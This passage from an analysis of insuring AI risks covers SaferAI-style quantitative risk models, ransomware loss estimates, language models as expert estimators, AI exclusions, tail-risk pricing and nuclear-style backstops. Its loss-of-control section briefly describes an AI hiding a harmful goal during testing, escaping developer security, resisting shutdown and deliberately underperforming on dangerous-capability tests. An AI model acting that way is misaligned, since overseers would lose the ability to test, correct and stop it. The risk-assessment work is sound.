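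No such attack has happened in Atlanta or, according to Carpenter and colleagues, in any other city. Insurers can still estimate the losses from one because they know which buildings and employers they cover and how much each policy would pay. The data call also supplies assumptions where they would otherwise have to guess. For workers' compensation, for example, they can assume that every employee in the area needs medical treatment and that there are no other costs.

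Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, regularly and on a larger scale. They sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to help make a chemical weapon and releases it in the New York subway, exposing 5,000 people. An insurer could work out how many of its life and health policies such an attack might affect. A liability claim against the AI's developer would be harder to estimate, because it would depend on whether a court held the developer responsible for someone else's crime.

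A failure at a major AI supplier is probably the easiest case to estimate. Suppose an insurer covers 1,500 businesses that depend on the same AI model, each of which would lose $40,000 for every day without it, and the policies start paying after the first day. A three-day outage would cost the insurer $120 million. The insurer can calculate this without knowing how likely the outage is, but it needs to know which customers depend on the model. A data call would give it a reason to ask them.

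The Atlanta data call covers losses but not probabilities. An insurer can use the losses to check whether it could survive the attack, but it also needs a probability to set a premium. *Dark Speculation* proposes that the underwriters estimate both, but the detail that helps them estimate the loss makes the probability harder to judge. The chance of a bomb exploding at a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. The insurer needs the chance of any attack of roughly that kind, so somebody has to decide which attacks are similar enough to count.

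The groups of scenarios must not overlap, or the insurer will count the same loss twice. For example, an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid could appear under both cyberattacks and energy failures. Losses also vary within each group, so one vivid scenario may not be typical of its group.

AI companies may already have some scenarios that insurers could use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. An insurer could start from these, although developers would have a reason to write mild scenarios if they expected them to affect their premiums. Scenarios may be worth writing even if nobody trusts the probabilities, because they can show where someone could stop a disaster.

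### Breaking a disaster into steps

Researchers led by the organization SaferAI start from the chain of events that turns an AI system's abilities into harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the whole range of a risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
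3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which AI gives no useful help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose measurements of AI systems, such as test scores, that could indicate how much they would change the baseline.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system had a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly losses.

The calculation in the last step is a longer version of λξ:

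expected yearly loss = frequency × probability that the whole chain of events succeeds × harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In one scenario, criminals lock the files of small companies and demand a ransom. For the baseline, the researchers assume that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. Each success costs the victim about $800,000, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year.

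They checked this baseline against an outside estimate of ransom payments. Their assumptions imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom. If every ransomware group collected about that much, the worldwide total would be roughly $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis estimated the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is reassuring, but the comparison tests only ransom payments, which are about a fifth of the estimated losses.

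An attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If an attack has five steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI also increases the number of attackers by half and the number of attempts per attacker by a fifth, yearly losses would almost quadruple, although no single input rose by more than half.

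Errors multiply in the same way. The ransomware model has ten quantities that AI might change. If experts overestimated each of them by 20%, the estimated loss would be about six times too high. Breaking a risk into steps makes each question easier to answer, but it makes the total more accurate only if the experts' errors are small or offset one another.

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers ran a *Delphi* study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert did this for five levels of AI capability, which came to 50 sets of estimates per round.

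The capability levels came from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. An expert would consider an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate how often criminals using it would succeed at each step. A new AI system's test scores can then go into the model without another round of interviews. Relying on test scores also gives anyone who wants a lower risk estimate a reason to game the tests.

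Some of the links between the benchmarks and crime are weak. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography tasks, but they concede that neither benchmark is a good fit. They also doubt that the size of a ransom has much to do with either benchmark.

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, combines the experts' answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them, so mixing different experts' answers in one calculation would cancel out some of this pessimism and make the final range look too narrow.

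### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. That AI could solve about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimates generally rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve both benchmarks. After more than a year of rapid progress, today's AI is probably closer to that hypothetical AI than to the AI of 2025. The AI of 2025 increased the estimated loss most for invoice fraud by amateurs, but otherwise there was no clear pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

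These results use estimates from language models instead of experts, because Murray and colleagues had human estimates for only the ransomware scenario. For that scenario, the language models' estimates imply an expected loss of between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year with the AI of October 2025, excluding the highest and lowest 5% of calculations. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end, even though ransomware is a familiar crime with many victims.

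This range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary between good and bad years. An insurer has to allow for both. If about 128 attacks succeed each year and they are independent, chance alone would change the number by only about 9% from year to year. Almost all of the risk load would therefore cover the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

The human experts' estimates were so lopsided that the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual calculations. Expected loss is an average, so a premium based on it would depend mainly on the most pessimistic quarter of the calculations. An insurer that charged for the typical calculation instead would collect too little if the experts' ranges were right.

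The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that criminals have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not adopt AI. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high, but the researchers expect the method to underestimate risks in which a few enormous losses account for most of the total.

To set a premium for a particular developer, an insurer needs more than an accurate estimate of the losses AI adds. Suppose AI adds $100 million a year to ransomware losses, and one developer's systems are responsible for 30% of that. If courts would make the developer pay for one loss in ten, its expected liability is $3 million a year. The risk model estimates only the $100 million, so the insurer has to find the developer's share of the losses, and the fraction of those it would have to pay for, elsewhere. The insurer would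 also have to repeat the calculation for many other scenarios, since the researchers do not regard their nine as covering all cyber risk.

### Language models as estimators

This method is limited mainly by the availability of human experts. Few people understand both AI and the relevant danger, and a single scenario can take them weeks or months of part-time work. For the cyber study, the researchers therefore had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, each with a different professional background. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

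In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

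Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and the human experts' estimates were not a very reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might hope. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

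The language model made some errors that would affect a premium. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the prompt stated that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two scenarios, its estimated losses were lower when criminals had access to the AI of 2025 than when they did not. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would slow down skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges it gave.

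The effect of a narrow range is easy to miss. For quantities such as costs, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline cost of an attack has a lowest value of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a highest value of $20 million. The expected loss is $4 million. An estimator who thinks AI will make the attack worse raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million. The expected loss falls by 70%, to about $1.2 million, even though the most likely value rose.

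Averaging estimates from five invented experts may also be little more accurate than using one. If five people make independent errors of similar size, averaging their answers cuts the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 8%. The researchers found that the language model's characters disagreed less than the human experts did, which could mean that the characters were better informed, or just that the same model produced all their answers.

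In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also gave the language model two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates were consistent, but they could still be wrong. To test a human reviewer, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three changes. This is encouraging for the baseline, which can be checked against facts, but only one reviewer was tested.

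In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) take the idea further and propose language models as a general substitute for expert panels in risk assessment. Fritz also worked on the cyber study. Lorenz and Fritz argue that language models have learned from a large technical literature, have given well-calibrated probabilities on forecasting questions, and cost so little that analysts could use them far more widely than human panels.

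The low cost could let an insurer rerun its estimates whenever a developer released a new system. But a good record on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to AI disasters, whether the forecaster is a language model or a person.

### What incident records would add

A good database of AI incidents would let insurers replace some of these judgments with counts. Murray and colleagues consider incident reports too scarce for reliable statistics and point out that old incidents may reveal little about new AI systems. Such records can be slow to build up, as they have been in cyber insurance. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Insurers therefore see few of these losses in their claims, and many victims have reasons not to disclose the rest.

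For pricing, a database would need to record the cost of each incident and how much people were using the AI, as well as what went wrong. Suppose reported incidents rise from 20 to 50 in a year while the number of businesses using AI agents rises from 1 million to 5 million. The rate has halved, from 20 to 10 incidents per million businesses. An insurer that looked only at the total would raise its price when it should probably lower it. The insurer would also have to consider whether victims had become more or less willing to report incidents.

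The number of incidents determines how precisely an insurer can estimate their rate. If incidents are independent, the standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of incidents. After 4 incidents, it is half the estimate, and after 100 it is a tenth. A database might reach 100 useful cases fairly quickly for common failures, such as AI agents making mistaken payments, but hopefully never for disasters costing billions of dollars.

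Records of small failures can help estimate the chance of a large disaster if the two share some of the same steps. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which break often enough to provide statistics. A database of AI incidents could include attacks that succeeded at the first three steps and failed at the fourth. The cyber researchers say they lack this information because criminals rarely publicize their failures and companies don't always disclose attacks.

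Incident records would also make it possible to test the models. If a model predicts that AI will increase a certain kind of loss tenfold and yearly losses barely change, the model is probably wrong. Murray and colleagues also plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare how well people perform attacks with and without AI. A track record of accurate predictions would give an underwriter more reason to trust the method than any amount of agreement among experts. Building one would take time, and AI would keep improving in the meantime, so it could be hard to tell which generation of AI had caused a change in losses.

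### When there is no baseline

The method is best suited to misuse, because criminals and terrorists caused harm before they had AI. A researcher can start from the rate before AI and estimate the increase. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* does this for engineered or accidentally released diseases, using forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The forecasts are for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

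The difference of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. These probabilities are also judgments of uncertain accuracy, but the experts could at least consider past epidemics, laboratory accidents and terrorist groups when estimating the 0.3%.

In a loss-of-control disaster, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, so there is no pre-AI rate to start from. Multiplying a baseline of zero by any increase still gives zero, so researchers have to estimate the whole risk directly. The cyber researchers describe a milder version of this problem for amateur hackers who might use AI to attack targets they could never attack before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, but they believe their method can still cover it because such a disaster would also have an actor, a sequence of steps and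 a measurable harm.

Analysts can list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, but the probability of each step is hard to estimate. For example, an AI system might have to acquire a harmful goal, hide it during testing, escape its developer's security and then resist attempts to shut it down. If experts can say only that each of these four steps has a probability between 20% and 50%, the chance of all four lies between 0.16% and 6.25%, a 39-fold range. If they can say only that each is between 10% and 90%, the range is more than 6,500-fold. Tests and small incidents could narrow the range for the early steps, but it would be much harder to learn about the last one safely.

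The steps are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But an AI system capable enough to defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the others for the same reason. If there is a 5% chance of this, all three fail together about one time in 20, roughly 50 times as often. Murray and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Every estimate that relied on those tests would then be too low.

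A causal model could still help an insurer decide how much to discount a premium for a safeguard. If good evidence shows that the safeguard halves the probability of one step necessary for a disaster and leaves the other steps unchanged, then it halves the expected loss from that disaster, whatever the other probabilities are. The insurer could take 50% off the part of the premium that covers this loss without knowing how likely the disaster is. But it would need some other way to set the amount before the discount.

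## What insurers cover today and where their capital runs out

The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that insurers do not yet model or price AI risk in general liability policies, the standard cover that businesses buy against injuring other people or damaging their property. Many insurers are instead preparing to exclude AI from these policies, while a few specialists sell small amounts of separate AI cover. Insurers may be avoiding the risk because nobody can measure it, but they might also refuse a risk they understand well, because a single event could bankrupt them or because customers won't pay enough. Better data would help only with measurement. Insurers would need more capital to survive a very large loss, and a higher price or a subsidy if customers won't pay enough.

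### Taking AI out of standard policies

Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this *silent* cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images or code). *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one exclusion that applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.

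CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. In August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force. No *admitted* product, meaning one sold by an insurer licensed in the customer's state, replaced the excluded cover. The figure counts records rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

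These numbers are weak evidence that AI is uninsurable. A regulator can approve an exclusion without ruling on whether anyone could price the risk, and an insurer that files for one may never use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. An insurer that could price AI risk might also exclude it from a general policy in order to charge extra for it, just as home insurers often exclude floods and sell flood cover separately.

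The exclusions can still leave large gaps in cover. W.R. Berkley's version applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI in the complaint. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Many customers may not have noticed the change. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 businesses in early 2025 and found that more than 60% of medium and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI.

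A widely used chart exaggerates the gap in insurance for AI losses. The Geneva Association adapted it from a chart by the broker Aon, and it compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count includes combinations no one would expect a policy to cover, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy, and a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. The chart can also understate the gap. It lists bodily injury and property damage as available under general liability policies, but ISO's new form removes that cover.

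### What specialists sell

There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, one-thousandth of the roughly $50 billion upper limit for an insurable catastrophe. Munich Re has sold a narrower product since 2018. It tests a customer's AI model, agrees on an acceptable error rate, and pays if the model does worse. An insurer can measure that risk by running the model on enough examples, but it learns little from this about what the model might do outside its usual task.

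Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers distinguish between types of AI risk rather than accepting or rejecting AI as a whole. Some specialize in models whose accuracy declines over time, while others focus on false statements or deepfakes. Of the risks outside conventional insurance, Leung and colleagues consider only the failure of an AI model that many customers share to be genuinely new. Their results describe what insurers advertise, so the contracts may cover less.

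Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, think most of the worry about AI's insurability will prove misplaced. They note that insurers have already paid some AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. Their view is plausible for ordinary errors. Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, safety standards and catastrophe models. They expect risks such as engineered pathogens and loss of control to need other sources of money, including governments, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

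The companies that build the most capable AI models already want more insurance than they can get, even for ordinary legal risks such as copyright claims, let alone catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement.

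Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the warning also covers insurers' expertise. Insurers may therefore not know how to price such a loss, in addition to being unable to cover it.

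The warning in the prospectus shows that one of the leading developers does not count on being able to pass its largest risks to insurers. But companies write prospectuses cautiously because shareholders can sue over undisclosed dangers, so the warning is not an estimate of how much insurers could pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can help a company set money aside, but unless the captive buys reinsurance, the company still bears its own losses. Developers can also pass losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A business that pays $100,000 a year for an AI system and loses $10 million could recover at most $100,000 under those terms, and its own insurance might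 exclude the rest.

### AI against the nine criteria

In October 2025, the Geneva Association applied Berliner's nine criteria to businesses' use of generative AI and identified maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the main problems. It expects that, in the medium term, generative AI losses will become frequent enough to analyze. In its detailed discussion of this result, CSIS correctly reports that AI fails on those three criteria, that five others are under strain and that one presents little difficulty. In its list of key judgments, however, CSIS mistakenly replaces average loss with loss frequency and describes all six remaining criteria as at risk.

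The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the count.

AI errors may not meet the criterion of *randomness*, because they can repeat whenever the same conditions occur. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line lets through an entire defective batch, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Testing can uncover some of these errors, so insurers could reduce part of the problem through better measurement.

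The *maximum possible loss* can be too large for insurers' capital. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1 trillion of capital, which also has to support every home, car and business policy they have sold. A $20 trillion disaster would cost about 20 times that much, so they couldn't cover it in full even if they knew its probability exactly.

CSIS overstates the case against AI on *average loss*. It lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes them all to AI confidently generating false content. But the settlement was over pirated books, and the fraud was committed by criminals who used AI as a tool. The $110 million is the amount claimed, and nobody has paid it. An underwriter would put these cases in separate categories,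 each with a narrower range of losses. A $25 million policy limit would also keep the insurer's average payment moderate.

*Loss frequency* depends on the kind of loss. Insurers will probably see many claims for mistaken payments and false statements. The Geneva Association considered only risks to businesses and left wider risks to society for separate study. AI disasters costing tens of billions of dollars would also fail the frequency criterion, because they would be too rare.

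*Information asymmetry* is the gap between what the customer and the insurer know. A Lloyd's survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. The Geneva Association found that businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in buying cover, which suggests adverse selection. An insurer can narrow the gap by inspecting customers, as Munich Re does. Insurers that don't may be deterred by low profits, since an inspection can cost more than a small policy earns.

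The extra amount businesses say they would pay to insure generative AI may not be an *adequate premium*. More than two-thirds of the surveyed businesses said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included it, but fewer than 40% of the smallest did, and the Geneva Association advises caution about these answers. For a business that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% more is $10,000. If the business had a 1% annual chance of losing everything the policy covered, that $10,000 would cover only the expected loss on a $1 million policy, leaving nothing for the risk load or expenses.

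*Acceptable cover limits* depend on the buyer's needs. A $25 million limit may suit a company with one customer-service chatbot, but it would be almost useless to a developer facing claims from thousands of businesses.

The last two criteria, *public policy* and *legality*, cause fewer problems. Insurers can exclude deliberate harm, such as a defamatory deepfake, and still cover accidents. Insuring AI liability is generally legal, but who is liable for many kinds of AI harm is unsettled, so insurers have to guess how courts will decide.

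### One fault, hundreds of claims

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that produces 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The possibility of simultaneous losses greatly changes the price of cover, as the following example shows.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It expects 10 claims a year, which cost $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs a reserve of about $94 million to cover claims up to three standard deviations above that total. At the 5% return that investors wanted in earlier examples, the reserve costs about $5 million a year. Each business therefore pays about $105,000 a year, before expenses.

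Now suppose that 400 of the businesses use the same AI model, and their entire risk comes from a hidden fault in it. The fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and it would hit all 400 at once. Each business still has a 1% annual chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year. But about once a century, a single fault will cost the insurer $4 billion. Keeping $4 billion available costs about $200 million a year, so the average price rises to about $300,000, although no customer has become riskier.

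Better information would not lower this price much, because most of it covers the cost of capital. An insurer that declined this business would do so for lack of capital rather than lack of knowledge. If the chance of the fault could be anything from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, the expected loss from it would be between $8 million and $80 million a year, but the capital would cost $200 million in either case. With the $60 million of expected losses from the other 600 businesses, the insurer would need between $268 million and $340 million. The higher figure is less than 30% above the lower one, even though the probability varies tenfold.

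The insurer could look for customers that use other models, but three companies supply most business deployments, so large groups of its customers would still share a model. It could also limit its total payment for any one fault to $500 million, in which case each of the 400 businesses would receive $1.25 million toward its $10 million loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude this kind of loss for now, even though they want insurers to cover AI explicitly. This would protect insurers but leave their customers with the risk that is hardest for a single business to control.

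### When the average has no limit

The previous example assumed that everyone knew how large the loss would be. For AI disasters, the size is uncertain as well, and insurers often describe such losses with a *Pareto distribution*. The probability that a loss *Z* exceeds some amount *z* is

P(*Z* > *z*) = (*m* / *z*)ᵅ, for *z* above *m*

where *m* is the smallest loss considered and α is the *tail exponent*, which determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. The average loss is α*m* / (α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

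For example, when α = 1, losses become exactly ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, as in one of the earlier extrapolations from small AI losses. Losses between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the average as those between $100 million and $1 billion, which are ten times larger but ten times rarer. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included.

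A cap on the insurer's payment makes the average finite. The table gives the expected payment for a single loss above $10 million. For the three values of α, losses become roughly 20, 10 or 5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

| Cap on the payment | α = 1.3 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $33 million | $49 million | $84 million |
| $20 billion | $40 million | $86 million | $303 million |
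| $10 trillion | $43 million | $148 million | $2.1 billion |
| No cap | $43 million | Infinite | Infinite |

No real loss can be infinite, because courts cannot award more money than exists and a developer cannot pay more than it has. But with a limit of $10 trillion, the expected payment still varies by a factor of almost 50 depending on α. A $500 million cap reduces that factor to 2.6. The cap therefore makes the expected payment much less sensitive to how heavy the tail is, as well as limiting the worst loss.

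Estimating α takes a lot of data. If an insurer has records of 25 losses and the best estimate of α is 1, the standard error is 0.2, so the true value could easily be between 0.6 and 1.4. Some values in that range imply a finite average loss and others an infinite one. With 400 losses, the range would narrow to about 0.9 to 1.1, which still includes both possibilities. The narrower range also assumes that small and large losses follow the same curve.

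Even when the average is finite, a short record can be very misleading. If α is 1.1, the largest 1 in 2,000 losses account for half of the average loss. An insurer with 100 claims on file has about a 95% chance of having seen none of these large losses. Trout and colleagues report signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier, as incidents have progressed from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A few examples cannot establish the value of α, but they are a reason not to assume it will stay constant.

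In a 2009 article on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of moving one more dollar from the present to an uncertain future is infinite. Under this *dismal theorem*, society should be willing to make almost any sacrifice now to be slightly better off in a catastrophe.

The theorem combines two ideas. First, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Second, because people have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes can vary, they should consider extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the value of an extra dollar rises 100-fold each time consumption falls tenfold, but each such fall is only ten times less likely than the one before. Each further fall then adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the previous one,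 so the total has no limit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If it applied generally, society would have to pay without limit to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinity disappears once the value of an extra dollar is capped. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe then depends on much more than whether the tail is heavy. Weitzman also had to impose a limit to get usable numbers, and acknowledged that the results depended heavily on it.

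These objections make the theorem a poor guide to how much a government should spend, but they do not show what the right limit is. They matter less to an insurer, because the theorem is about how much society values avoiding ruin, while an insurer owes only the amount in its contract. A policy capped at $50 million has an expected loss of at most $50 million per event, whatever an extra dollar would be worth to the survivors, and someone else has to bear the losses above the cap.

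### A cap for insurers and a backstop above it

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers pooled their capital to offer $60 million of liability cover per reactor, even though they had almost no accident records. They refused to go higher because the possible losses were too large. CSIS writes that private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, but that is true only of the largest losses.

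In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million in government coverage above the private insurance and limited total liability for a nuclear accident to the sum of the two. In return, reactor owners paid the government an indemnity fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce. The owner of a reactor with a capacity of 3 million kilowatts paid $90,000 a year.

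If the government's layer paid either nothing or the full $500 million, that fee would match the expected loss at an annual probability of about 1 in 5,600. But the fee was based on the reactor's power, not on an estimate of that probability. Power is easy to measure and has some connection to how much radioactive material an accident could release. Charging by power made the arrangement workable without measuring the risk, but owners of equally powerful reactors paid the same fee however carefully they ran them, so the fee gave them no reason to make their reactors safer.

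Congress later moved most of the burden to the industry. Each reactor site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. By the early 1980s, these contributions had replaced the government's indemnity for large reactors, and the fee for that indemnity ended too. The law leaves Congress to decide what to do about losses above the total.

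CSIS recommends a similar structure for AI. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million, an industry pool covers losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government covers losses above that. Based on the table, a private insurer whose cover stops at $500 million would expect to pay between $33 million and $84 million for a loss above $10 million, depending on α. If the pool covered losses from $500 million to $20 billion, its expected payment would be between about $7 million and $218 million, a more than 30-fold range. Above $20 billion, the expected loss could be small or infinite.

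The insurer would still have to estimate how often losses happen, but errors in that estimate would cost it less. Suppose it sets aside the full $500 million for a single developer, at a cost of $25 million a year, and the annual chance of paying it all is between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is then between $0.5 million and $5 million a year, so the annual price before expenses is between $25.5 million and $30 million. A large AI developer could afford $30 million even if that turned out to be too high.

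The backstop transfers the larger losses to a pool and a government that can tolerate a much less accurate price, but the losses remain just as hard to measure. The US Congress created a backstop for terrorism insurance when private insurers withdrew after the September 11 attacks, and critics regard it as a subsidy that encourages carelessness. But Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped offering cover. A government that waited until then would have to design a backstop during the crisis.

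Nuclear power was also a much simpler case than AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, supervised by one agency, and an accident at one is easy to locate. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, some of which might blame other software. The law would have to specify which losses count as one event and who decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

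An industry pool would also have few members. If five developers shared a $20 billion obligation equally, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. They might not all be able to pay, but the prospect of owing that much would give every developer a strong interest in how carefully its competitors work.

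### Whether compulsory cover would make insurers study the causes

Cristian Trout thinks compulsory insurance could produce the knowledge that insurers now lack. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the history of nuclear power, he proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure that liability. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to predict how a court would divide blame among several companies.

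An insurer that covers rare catastrophes cannot rely on claims statistics, and a single accident could cost it decades of premiums. Trout expects such an insurer to build causal models, monitor its customers, advise them on safety and even lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. Unless cover is mandatory, judgment-proof developers have little reason to buy it, so insurers have little reason to pay for this work.

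In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets conditions for such a mandate:

- It should cover catastrophes rather than routine losses. Developers already lose customers and reputation when their products fail in ordinary ways, but the market does much less to discourage a rare disaster that mostly harms outsiders.
- It should encourage a specialized insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. A single insurer could recover the cost of expensive research, whereas competing insurers might copy one another's models or win customers by asking fewer questions.
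- It should not let developers satisfy the requirement with a pure captive, because a developer that insures itself gains no outside inspector and no additional money for victims.

Cyber insurance shows what can happen when insurers compete without these conditions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while requiring little security from their customers. They also suggest that insurers helped finance ransomware by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. Trout's proposal could avoid some of these problems, since a mutual would have no rivals to undercut it. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might all prefer lenient rules.

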